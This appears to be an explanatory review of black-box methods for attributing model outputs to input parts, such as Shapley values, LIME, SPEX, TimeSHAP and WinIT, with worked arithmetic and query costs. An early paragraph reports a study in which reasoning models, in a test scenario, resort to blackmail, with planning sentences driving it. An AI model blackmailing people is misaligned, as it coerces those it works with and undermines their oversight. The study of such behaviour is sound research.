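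An input can also affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that suggested a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They picked 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they chose a run in which the model gave the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations.

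The model gave the suggested answer more often as more of the reasoning written with the hint was moved into the prompt without it, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small steps in the reasoning, and its effect remained after the hint was removed from the prompt. A user who deleted the hint but kept the reasoning fixed would therefore underestimate the hint's effect.

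When a model regenerates its reasoning after a step is deleted, it may write that step again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the reasoning. They applied the method to four models in a test scenario where a model can resort to blackmail. All types of sentence seemed about equally important when they removed each idea only once. After they kept it out completely, sentences that planned the blackmail had the clearest effect, while sentences about the model's own survival had almost none.

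### How many samples are enough

Each regenerated answer is a random draw, so part of any difference between two versions is chance. Suppose a model gives a certain answer in 70 of 100 samples with a word in the prompt, and in 60 of 100 without it. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.067

The difference of 0.10 is about 1.5 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.23, so the word may have no effect.

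The user can work out beforehand how many samples would settle the matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 70% to 60% at the 5% significance level, each version needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.10² ≈ 353

A 50-word prompt has 51 versions, one for each word plus the original, so testing every word takes about 18,000 calls. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many calls. Even then, a user who tests 50 words at the 5% level can expect two or three false alarms if none of the words matters. A stricter level of 0.1% per word largely prevents this, but raises the total from 18,000 calls to about 39,000. The cost of these calls is one reason to query a cheaper open model instead of a closed one.

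Many services let the user set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most probable token every time. This removes most of the randomness but also hides many of the effects. If the answer is a single word and a change to the input lowers its probability from 0.70 to 0.60, the model gives the same answer both times, and the measured effect is zero.

### Comparing whole samples of answers

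Counting works when the answers fall into a few categories, but two pieces of free advice almost never match word for word. For such cases, Rauba and colleagues propose Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA). It replaces one word at a time with near-synonyms, which GPT-4 supplied in their experiments. "Defendant", for instance, becomes "accused", "respondent" or "litigant". The user samples a set of answers to each version, 40 by default in the published code, and turns every answer into an embedding. DBSA then computes the energy distance between the two sets:

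E = 2A − B − C

A is the average distance between an answer to the original prompt and an answer to the changed one. B is the average distance between two answers to the original prompt, and C is the same for the changed prompt. E is 2A − B − C, so if A is 0.12 and both B and C are 0.10, E is 0.04. If changing the prompt has no effect, answers to different prompts are about as far apart as answers to the same prompt, and E is close to zero.

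A permutation test shows whether E is larger than chance would produce. The software pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups several hundred times, and recalculates E for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits with an E at least as large as the observed one.

Rauba and colleagues demonstrate DBSA on short legal and medical texts. In a software contract, "agreement", "California" and "AI software" had large effects, while "product" and "governed" had small ones. They consider this reassuring, but they had no independent record of which words the model used. In a note about a patient with heart failure, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, which they take as a sign that the model was stable. Small samples make that conclusion weak. With 40 samples per version, the standard error in the 70%-against-60% example would be 0.106, larger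 than the effect of 0.10.

DBSA also averages the p-values over the synonyms, which can hide a real effect. If one synonym changes the answers drastically (p = 0.001) and two others do nothing (p = 0.6 and 0.7), the average is 0.43 and the word appears to have no effect. Because the replacements are synonyms, a low score means only that the exact wording did not matter. A diagnosis may depend entirely on the word "swelling" but stay the same when "oedema" replaces it.

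The rankings differed greatly between models. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.14, and the highest value for any pair of the seven models was 0.44. Rauba and colleagues attribute the variation to differences between the models, but noise in the rankings would also produce low correlations. Running DBSA twice on the same model would help distinguish the two explanations. They found that the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fluctuated with few samples and stabilized with more.

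### One answer to each of many versions

gSMILE spreads its queries differently. Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, create many versions of a prompt by dropping or replacing words, and take one answer to each. They measure how far each answer is from the original one with the Word Mover's Distance, the least total distance that the words of one text must travel in embedding space to become the words of the other. They then fit a linear model that predicts this distance from which words a version kept, and each word's coefficient is its score. Versions close to the original prompt count for more, with a weight of

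w = exp(−(δ/σ)²)

where δ is the version's distance from the original prompt and σ is a setting. A version at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02.

Since every answer contributes to every word's score, some of the sampling noise averages out. But gSMILE runs a significance test on each version and discards those whose answers did not change significantly. This step is questionable because a version that leaves the answer unchanged is evidence that the missing words did not matter.

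Dehghani and colleagues tested gSMILE on three older models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 2.1. Using ten prompts, they marked the words they considered essential and checked whether gSMILE scored these above the rest. The results were 0.84, 0.84 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This again tests plausibility, since a model may rely on words that people consider unimportant. They also added one irrelevant token to the end of each prompt and compared the sets of important words before and after. The overlap was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama and 0.44 for Claude, where 1 means identical sets, so a trivial change to the prompt often changed the explanation.

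The linear model also fit poorly. When Dehghani and colleagues used 32 versions of the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", the model accounted for about 70% of the weighted variation in the answers. With 256 versions, the figure fell to 43% for GPT-3.5, 24% for Llama and 27% for Claude. A fit to few data points tends to look better than it is, but the drop remained after a correction for the number of words, from 64% to 41% for GPT-3.5. The unexplained variation could be sampling noise or the effect of words acting in combination, and one answer per version is not enough to tell which.

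## Scoring each part of the input

The next step is to turn these measurements into an attribution score for each part of the input, which can be a token, a word, a sentence or a whole document. The methods differ in which parts they remove together and in how they divide an effect among the parts that jointly produce it.

The phrase "not bad" is enough to show the differences. Suppose a sentiment classifier produces these scores:

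| Words kept | Positive score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| "not" | 0.40 |
| "bad" | 0.10 |
| "not bad" | 0.70 |

Each word lowers the score on its own, but together they raise it by 0.20. Below, f(S) is the model's output when only the parts in the set S remain, and n is the number of parts. Every value of f depends on how the user removes the other parts, as described earlier.

### Leave-one-out

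Many papers call leave-one-out occlusion. Its formula is

score of part i = f(all parts) − f(all parts except i)

"Not" scores 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, and "bad" scores 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. The scores add up to 0.90, although the phrase changed the output by only 0.20. The total is too high because the favourable meaning needs both words, so leave-one-out gives each word full credit for it. Each score still correctly measures how much the output falls if the user deletes only that word.

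The method needs n + 1 queries, one for each part and one for the original input, the fewest of any method here. In the MExGen tests described above, it did nearly as well as more elaborate scores.

Leave-one-out fails worst when parts of the input are redundant. Suppose that for "a superb, wonderful film", the model outputs 0.90 with either adjective or both, and 0.50 with neither. Deleting either word alone changes nothing because the other is still there, so both words score zero, even though deleting them together lowers the output by 0.40. A zero from leave-one-out is therefore weak evidence that a part did not matter. A quick check is to delete all the low-scoring parts at once and see whether the output changes.

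### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the early 1950s as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In a text, the parts are the members and the change in the model's output is the winnings. The parts join the input one at a time in some order, and each is credited with the change it makes on joining. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

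φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( f(S with i) − f(S) )

The sum covers every set S of parts that does not include i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

The two words in "not bad" can be added in only two orders. Adding "not" first takes the score from 0.50 to 0.40, a change of −0.10. Adding it second takes the score from 0.10 to 0.70, a change of +0.60. The average for "not" is 0.25. For "bad", the changes are −0.40 when it is added first and +0.30 when it is added second, so its average is −0.05. The two averages sum to 0.20, the phrase's total effect. The averages always sum to the total effect, because the changes within any order add up to the difference between the scores of the full and empty inputs.

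Shapley values also split the credit between the redundant adjectives. Whichever adjective is added first gets 0.40 and the other gets nothing, so each averages 0.20 over the possible orders.

The averages can mislead, though. Deleting "bad" lowers the score by 0.30, even though its value of −0.05 suggests that deleting it would raise the score slightly. That value averages cases where "bad" lowers the score on its own with cases where it raises the score next to "not". Leave-one-out is better for finding out what a deletion would do, while Shapley values are suited to dividing the whole effect among the parts.

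An exact calculation needs all 2^n versions of an input with n parts, which is over a million for 20 parts. In practice, software estimates the scores by sampling. It adds the parts one by one in a random order, records how much each part changes the model's output, and averages each part's changes over m orders. The empty and full inputs are the same in every order, so each needs only one query, and the total is m(n − 1) + 2 queries.

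The standard error is the standard deviation of a part's changes divided by √m, where m is the number of orders. The changes for "bad" are −0.40 and +0.30 equally often, so their standard deviation is 0.35. For a part whose changes vary this much, the standard error after 100 orders is 0.035, which is too large to establish that a value of −0.05 is negative. After about 400 orders, it falls to 0.018.

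SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, is the best-known software for Shapley values. Its model-agnostic version, KernelSHAP, estimates them with a weighted linear regression that gives the most weight to versions of the input with nearly all or nearly none of the parts removed. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post on applying such methods to language models, estimates that this takes a couple of hundred calls or more, depending on the length of the text and how much the output varies. Treating several tokens as one part, as the post does with the three tokens of "Palm Coast", reduces n.

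### LIME and other linear fits

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box around one input. Like gSMILE, its variant for generated text described above, it fits a linear formula to the outputs for many changed inputs. The scores are the coefficients β_i that minimize

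Σ_z w(z) · ( f(z) − b − Σ_i β_i z_i )² + λ Σ_i |β_i|

Here z is one version of the input, z_i is 1 if part i is present and 0 if not, and b is a constant. The weight w(z) is larger for versions close to the original. The last term, called the LASSO penalty, pushes small coefficients to exactly zero.

With equal weights and no penalty, the best formula for "not bad" is

0.325 + 0.25 × (1 if "not" is present) − 0.05 × (1 if "bad" is present)

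The slopes equal the Shapley values, as they always do with two parts. With three or more parts they can differ, because the equal-weight fit gives every set of other parts the same weight, while Shapley values give every set size the same total weight. Game theorists call the slopes of the equal-weight fit Banzhaf values.

The formula predicts 0.525 for the full phrase, where the model's output is 0.70. No linear formula can do much better across all four versions, because the words interact. Their interaction is the part of the joint effect that their separate effects do not add up to:

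f("not bad") − f("not") − f("bad") + f(none) = 0.70 − 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.70

The equal-weight fit spreads this 0.70 evenly as an error of 0.175 on each version.

The choice of weights changes the scores a lot. The gSMILE formula, with σ set to one word, gives a weight of 1 to the full phrase, 0.37 to a version with one word missing and 0.02 to the empty one. With these weights, the slopes become about 0.56 and 0.26, close to leave-one-out. The fit now predicts 0.69 for the full phrase but −0.13 for the empty one, which is impossible for a probability. The redundant adjectives drop from 0.20 each with equal weights to about 0.02. A user who reports LIME scores should therefore also report the weighting.

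The user decides how many versions to query. Without the penalty, a fit needs at least n + 1 versions to determine its coefficients, and several times as many if the outputs are noisy.

### Attributing an answer to its sources

The penalty is most useful when the input has many parts but only a few matter, as is typically the case when a language model answers questions from supplied documents. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines context attribution as finding which parts of the context, if any, led the model to generate a particular statement. The aim is to distinguish statements based on the context from misreadings and fabrications.

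*ContextCite* uses a form of fixed-answer scoring that multiplies the probabilities of the response's tokens instead of averaging their logarithms. It hides parts of the context and fits a LASSO to the resulting probabilities. If 3 of 100 sentences contain the answer, most of the other 97 should get a coefficient of zero.

Scoring takes fewer queries when only a few parts of the input matter. As a rule of thumb from compressed sensing, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of parts that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of parts. Going from 100 sentences to 10,000 would then roughly double the number of queries if the same few sentences matter.

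Random removal also works better than leave-one-out when the input repeats a fact. If each sentence has a one-half chance of being hidden, both copies of the fact disappear in about a quarter of the versions. The response becomes less probable in those versions, so both copies receive some credit. But the scores cannot show whether the two sentences repeat each other or whether the answer needed both, because either case can give them equal positive coefficients. Distinguishing the two cases requires interaction scores.

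### Searching for interactions with SPEX

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show what single-word scores miss. A sentiment model relies on "never" and "fails" as a pair, but the usual methods give each word its own positive score. Measuring every group of words is impractical for long inputs, since 100 words form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five. Methods that do this are therefore limited to around 20 words.

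SPEX (Spectral Explainer) rewrites the model's output as a sum with one term for every possible group T of parts, a form known as the Boolean Fourier transform:

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(number of parts of T that are in S) · F(T)

For "not bad", the coefficients F are 0.425 for the empty group, −0.125 for "not", 0.025 for "bad" and 0.175 for the pair. When both words are present, the two single-word terms change sign and the pair's term does not, so the sum is 0.425 + 0.125 − 0.025 + 0.175 = 0.70. The earlier scores can also be calculated from the coefficients. Multiplying the single-word coefficients by −2 gives 0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad", and multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the interaction of 0.70.

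A text with n parts has 2^n coefficients, too many to measure. SPEX relies on nearly all of them being close to zero (sparsity) and on the large ones belonging to small groups, usually of fewer than five parts (low degree).

If both hold, the problem resembles decoding a message sent over a noisy line. SPEX first queries the model on versions of the input chosen in a fixed pattern, which merges the coefficients into a few hundred sums. Since few coefficients are large, many sums contain just one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats the pattern, each time switching certain words between present and absent. A switch flips a coefficient's sign if the coefficient's group contains an odd number of the switched words, so the sequence of signs identifies the group. Kang and colleagues choose the switches using an error-correcting code, so SPEX can identify the group even if noise has corrupted some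 of the signs. SPEX subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other sums, which often reveals more coefficients.

The number of queries is about

3 · 2^b · 5 · log₂(n)

where b sets how many coefficients SPEX can separate. At the main setting of b = 8, inputs of 974 to 1,992 parts take 43,008 queries, and every doubling of the length adds only 3,840. Short inputs need 16,128 or more, so up to 14 words it is cheaper to run all 2^n versions.

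Kang and colleagues tested how well each explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000 random versions of an input. They measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Input | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
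| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions on several articles (HotpotQA), 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP), 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |

SPEX came first in every row, but on the long DROP passages its advantage over LIME is small given the more than 35,000 queries used. The experiments used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for the reviews and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for the questions.

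SHAP's negative figures look worse than they are. Adding each word's Shapley value to the score of the empty phrase predicts 0.75 for "not" and 0.45 for "bad", while the true scores are 0.40 and 0.10. R² over the four versions is −0.31. The equal-weight fit, which has the same slopes but a lower constant, reaches 0.35. Shapley values have to match the output exactly on the empty and full inputs, so they can be far off on partial inputs, which make up nearly all of the test versions.

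A high R² is also limited evidence, because it partly reflects how well a method predicts a model's behaviour on badly damaged text. Kang and colleagues replaced about half of the words in the test versions with the unknown-word token, which made nearly all inputs off-distribution for the instruction-tuned Gemma model described earlier.

SPEX can also suggest causes for the user to test. Kang and colleagues wrote a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a closed model, still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: the two occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues think the model may have been reproducing its answer to the famous original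 problem.

The small Llama model was right only 11.8% of the time on the same puzzle. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, a remark about not having stretched yet. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the remark should, if anything, help the model by giving it one more reason to leave the lever alone. This direct test is better evidence for SPEX's scores than the match between its top interaction and three sentences that people marked as necessary for a HotpotQA answer, because a model may not use the same sentences people would.

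### Fewer queries with ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of queries are too many for most users of a commercial model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a group of words has a large coefficient, smaller groups within it usually do too.

To check this, they took the largest coefficients for inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They removed one part at a time from each corresponding group and counted how often the smaller group also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, it did more than 80% of the time. They had found the coefficients by running SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9, so the check provides little evidence about inputs on which SPEX fails.

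ProxySPEX queries the model on random versions of the input and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree represents an interaction between two words by splitting on one and then, further down, on the other. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without querying the model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in the tests.

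The hierarchy matters because a tree chooses its splits one at a time. In the "not bad" example, the single-word coefficients are −0.125 and 0.025, so a first split on "not" improves the predictions, and a split on "bad" below it captures the interaction. Suppose instead that the scores were 0.70 for neither word, 0.10 for either word alone and 0.70 for both. Both single-word coefficients would be zero, so no first split would help, and the tree could easily miss the pair. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness when trees did poorly on an artificial function made of ten random groups of five parts with no smaller groups inside them.

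ProxySPEX makes α · n · log₂(n) queries for an input of n parts, with α between 2 and 8 in the experiments. Butler and colleagues report that it needs about a tenth as many queries as SPEX for equally faithful explanations. They also report that its R² is roughly 15% to 25% better than a plain LASSO's, and that removing the parts it picks changes the output over 20% more. The saving may shrink for long inputs, because n · log₂(n) grows much faster than log₂(n). At 1,000 parts and α = 8, the formula gives about 80,000 queries, nearly twice as many as SPEX at its main setting.

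For an input of 100 parts, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Queries for 100 parts |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 |
| LIME, no penalty | At least 101, usually several times more |
| Shapley values, 100 random orders | 9,902 |
| Shapley values, exact | About 10³⁰ |
| ProxySPEX, α = 2 to 8 | 1,329 to 5,315 |
| SPEX, b = 8 | 31,488 |

These counts assume that one query returns the number under study. If the service returns only text, the user has to multiply the counts by the number of samples per version.

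### A comparison on six language models

Shilpika and colleagues compared occlusion, LIME, ReAGent and two gradient-based methods with their own score, which averages over all tokens that could fill a gap. They used the same seven prompts as before and six of the eight models, and held each response fixed.

They used four measures of faithfulness. Three are like the measures in the MExGen and ReAGent tests, which remove the top-scoring tokens or keep only those tokens. The fourth, infidelity, is the error when the scores are used to predict how random changes to the input affect the model's output.

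Shilpika and colleagues conclude that their score beat the others or came close in most cases. Seven prompts are too few to rank six methods, especially if coming close counts as success. LIME and ReAGent also depend on settings such as the number of versions, and other settings might have changed the ranking. The new score has no such settings, which helps anyone who wants reproducible results.

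It also takes a lot of computation, because the average requires running the model for every token in the vocabulary at every position. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives GPT-5's vocabulary as about 200,000 tokens. At that size, a 20-token prompt would take 4 million runs. Shilpika and colleagues suggest including only the most probable tokens, but leave that to future work.

More useful, perhaps, is a second number that they calculate from the same runs. A near-zero score can mean that a token is irrelevant, or only that its neighbours make it predictable. The entropy of the candidates for the gap can distinguish the two:

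entropy = −Σ_w q(w) · ln q(w)

where q(w) is the probability that token w belongs there. If one word has a probability of 0.98 and another has 0.02, the entropy is about 0.1, and the neighbours nearly determine the word. If 100 words are equally likely, it is 4.6. A near-zero score with high entropy therefore suggests that almost any word could stand there without affecting the response.

They also replaced each token with its most likely alternatives and generated new responses from the models. The responses varied more when the replaced token had a large positive or negative score, and they matched the original less often. This test supports the scores more directly than the four measures do, because it shows that the scores are informative about regenerated answers as well as fixed ones.

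### Evidence from attention-free models

Few of these results come from attention-free models. Leave-one-out has the best evidence of this kind, because Kim and colleagues tested a form of it, input marginalization, on an LSTM and a convolutional network. The LSTMs in Jain and Wallace's comparison had an attention layer on top. Researchers have applied Shapley values to recurrent networks by scoring time steps, as the next section describes.

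The comparisons involving LIME by Kang and colleagues and by Shilpika and colleagues used only Transformers, as did the tests of SPEX, ProxySPEX and the probabilistic score on text. Butler and colleagues analysed image classifiers without attention, but they studied which training images influenced a prediction rather than which parts of an input sequence did. Cohen-Wang and colleagues present ContextCite as applicable to any existing language model. It can be applied so widely because it needs only output probabilities, but that does not show how well it works on an LSTM or Mamba.

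All of these methods would run on an attention-free model, but the assumptions behind SPEX and ProxySPEX might not hold there. In the one-number state-space model, the A_t of "very" and the A_t of "good" both multiply the contribution of "not", so in Mamba that contribution depends on three words at once. In a longer text, it depends on every word that follows. The large coefficients may still belong to small groups if most of these factors are close to 1, but they may not if single tokens often erase much of the memory. In that case, the user would have to check R² on fresh versions of the input before relying on the scores.

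## Recurrent models and effects that arrive later

A recurrent model can use old inputs only through its state, and their influence usually fades as new inputs arrive. Take a one-number model with the update

h_t = 0.9 h_(t−1) + x_t

After k further steps, an input's weight is 0.9^k, or about 0.12 after 20 steps and 0.005 after 50. Setting an input that old to zero barely changes the output, so a method that scores inputs one at a time will rank it near the bottom.

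Old inputs can still have a large combined effect. In a long sequence, the weights of all inputs at least 20 steps old add up to 0.9^20 / (1 − 0.9), or about 1.2, while the newest input has a weight of 1. If a patient's temperature has been one degree too high throughout a long record, those old readings together add more to the state than the latest one does, although none of them adds more than about 0.12. To see this combined effect, the user has to replace all the old readings at once.

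### When one token changes the memory

In Mamba, as mentioned earlier, the rate of fading depends on the input. *Mamba* includes a proof that the update in the simplest case is

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t

where g_t is a gate computed from the current token.

Suppose the state is 2 and the next token has a value of 1 and a gate of 0.1. The new state is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. If the user replaces that token with one that has the same value but a gate of 0.8, the new state is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. The token's contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.8, but the contribution of the earlier content falls from 1.8 to 0.4. A perturbation test measures only the net change of −0.7.

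The user can separate the two effects by repeating the swap with the earlier inputs blanked, so that the state starts at zero. The swap then raises the state by 0.7. Subtracting this from the original −0.7 gives an interaction of −1.4 between the token and the earlier content, which matches the amount erased.

One token can weaken everything before it because the retention factors multiply. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) also stresses this difference from attention. After 20 tokens with gates of 0.1, about 12% of the earlier content remains. If one of the 20 has a gate of 0.8 instead, only 2.7% remains. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes how the full Mamba design also mixes neighbouring tokens with short convolutions before the update, so changing a token can also change what the next few tokens write to the state.

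### TimeSHAP

In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) adapted Shapley values to explain recurrent models using only their inputs and outputs. They noted that KernelSHAP, as people usually apply it, changes only the newest input and leaves the recurrent state unchanged. The newest input then gets credit for the whole prediction, even if the model relied mainly on earlier events.

TimeSHAP treats the input as a table with a column for each event, such as a login or a payment, and a row for each feature, such as the amount or the location. It scores events by replacing whole columns with average values from the training data, features by replacing whole rows, and single cells by replacing individual entries. In each case it estimates Shapley values from the model's outputs.

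Long histories have too many combinations of events to test, so TimeSHAP first looks for old events that it can group together. It splits the history into an older and a recent block and calculates an exact Shapley value for each, which takes only four versions of the input. Suppose the fraud score is 0.05 with both blocks replaced, 0.07 with only the older block kept, 0.80 with only the recent block kept, and 0.84 with both kept. The older block's value is the average of 0.07 − 0.05 and 0.84 − 0.80, or 0.03. This is above a tolerance of 0.025, so TimeSHAP would move the split one event further back and repeat the calculation. Once the older block's value falls below the tolerance, TimeSHAP treats that block as a single part.

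This check catches old events that are weak individually but strong together. It can miss events whose effects cancel. If one old event raises the score by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, the block's value may be close to zero, and TimeSHAP will not show either event.

Scoring cells requires more grouping, so TimeSHAP gives a separate score only to cells where an event with a large score crosses a feature with a large score. In a table of 60 events and 10 features, two such events and three such features cross in six cells. The remaining cells form seven groups, so TimeSHAP scores 13 parts instead of 600.

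### TimeSHAP on bank fraud

Bento and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to a GRU model that detects when a criminal has taken over a customer's bank account. The data contained about 20 million events. On the test set, the model caught 79.9% of the fraud while wrongly flagging 0.89% of legitimate cases.

They tried the grouping on 1,000 sequences that the model had flagged, with up to 32,000 combinations per explanation. A tolerance of 0.025 reduced the median length from 138.5 events to 14. The share of sequences short enough for an exact calculation rose from 10% to 58%. The standard deviation of the scores across ten repeated runs fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean. That is still a lot of variation, although scores close to zero can inflate this ratio.

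On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the fraud score and the earlier events for 59%. One flagged sequence had 286 events and a fraud score of 0.84, but the latest payment contributed just 0.001. A change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48, and the payment just before the latest one contributed 0.24, with a login and another payment between them. Fraud analysts have seen the same pattern in many stolen accounts, where a settings change is followed by a login and then payments. Changing only the latest payment would not have revealed this pattern.

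The analysts' agreement is evidence only that the explanations are plausible, but the results for age are stronger evidence. TimeSHAP gave the customer's age a high score, and a separate audit then found that the model's false-alarm rate differed for older customers. TimeSHAP also gave two features a score of zero in every sequence, and each turned out to be constant throughout the data.

TimeSHAP explains one prediction at a time, but models in intensive care often update their prediction with every new set of readings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extended TimeSHAP to explain each updated prediction from the readings available at that point.

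### FIT

A doctor may be less interested in why a patient's predicted risk is high than in why it has just risen. FIT (Feature Importance in Time), which Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, introduced, scores each new reading by how much of the latest change in the prediction it accounts for:

score = KL(p_now ‖ p_before) − KL(p_now ‖ p_partial)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier to compare sets of answers. The prediction p_now uses every reading up to the present, p_before leaves out all the latest readings, and p_partial adds back only the reading under study. To compute p_partial, FIT fills in the other latest readings with samples from a generator and averages the black box's outputs. The generator is a second model trained on similar records to predict plausible values.

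Suppose the predicted risk of death rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when a new set of readings arrives. The divergence between the new and old predictions is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) ≈ 0.38

If the risk is 0.5 when only the new blood pressure is known, the remaining divergence is 0.02. Blood pressure therefore scores 0.36, nearly the whole change. If the risk stays at 0.2 when only the new heart rate is known, heart rate scores zero. A reading that moves the prediction the wrong way, say to 0.1, gets a negative score of −0.37.

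Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on artificial data in which they knew the important readings. In one task, the correct output depended on different features in each of two hidden states, and the important readings were those at the moment the state changed. FIT scored 0.171 and the best competing method 0.041 on the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when the important readings rank above all others.

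They also used MIMIC-III, a set of records from about 40,000 intensive-care patients in Boston. Their recurrent model predicted deaths from vital signs and laboratory tests. Removing each patient's 50 highest-scoring readings lowered the model's AUC (how well it ranks patients who die above those who survive) by 0.133 with FIT and by 0.095 with the next best method. But they ran this test on patients whose predicted risk had changed sharply, which suits FIT because it explains changes. Several other methods did better than FIT on a model that predicts treatments such as ventilation.

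FIT credits a reading only for the change in the prediction at the moment the reading arrives. If a drug affects the predicted risk two hours after a nurse records it, FIT does not credit the record for that change. Tonekaboni and colleagues left such delayed effects to future work.

### WinIT

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, took up that problem with WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time). It measures how a reading at time a affects the prediction at a later time b:

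importance = i(a to b) − i(a + 1 to b)

Here i(a to b) is the change in the prediction at time b when WinIT hides every reading of the feature from a to b. A generator replaces the hidden readings with plausible values based on earlier ones.

The subtraction is necessary because neighbouring readings are similar. If WinIT hid only the 3:00 heart rate, the 4:00 and 5:00 readings would largely reveal it. Suppose hiding all three readings changes the 5:00 prediction by 0.50, and hiding only the last two changes it by 0.10. The 3:00 reading then gets a score of 0.40, the difference between the two. WinIT repeats this for every prediction in a window, which was ten steps long in the main tests, and averages the results.

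To test delayed effects, Leung and colleagues used series in which the correct output changes as soon as one feature spikes, and then a version in which it changes two steps later. Every black box in their main tests was a one-layer GRU. Besides FIT and WinIT, the table includes augmented occlusion, which replaces readings with other values of the same feature from the training data, and integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients as the input moves from a baseline to its real values. The last column shows how much AUC fell on MIMIC-III after each patient's 50 top-ranked readings were removed.

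| Method | Immediate effect | Effect two steps later | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.099 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.073 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.944 | 0.005 | 0.066 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.020 |

With a two-step delay, FIT ranked the decisive spike 168th out of 240 readings on average. WinIT needs a window long enough to cover the delay, and it did much better once the window reached three steps. Its results on hospital data followed a similar pattern when Leung and colleagues replaced the GRU with an LSTM or a convolutional network. WinIT has therefore superseded FIT for delayed effects.

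The method needs many queries, though. With three samples for each gap and a ten-step window, explaining a 48-hour record with 28 measurements taken every hour takes about 36,500 runs of the black box.

### Newer tests

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, tested these methods again on MIMIC-III, also with a one-layer GRU, and got a very different ranking. They argued that removing many readings at once can hide their effects. If one reading raises the predicted risk by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, removing both changes nothing. They therefore removed the readings one at a time, from the highest score down, and added up the changes:

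CPD = Σ_k |F(x_k) − F(x_(k+1))|

CPD stands for cumulative prediction difference, F is the model's output, and x_k is the input after k removals. In the example, the total is 0.6 instead of zero. The table shows the results after 50 removals, with zeros in place of the removed readings.

| Method | Access needed | CPD |
|---|---|---|
| TIMING | Gradients | 0.366 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.342 |
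| Augmented occlusion | Outputs | 0.120 |
| LIME | Outputs | 0.071 |
| WinIT | Outputs, plus a generator | 0.020 |
| FIT | Outputs, plus a generator | 0.015 |

TIMING is a version of integrated gradients that keeps random segments of the series unchanged during the calculation. In a related test that used average values instead of zeros, the gradient methods again beat augmented occlusion, so the zeros alone probably don't explain their lead.

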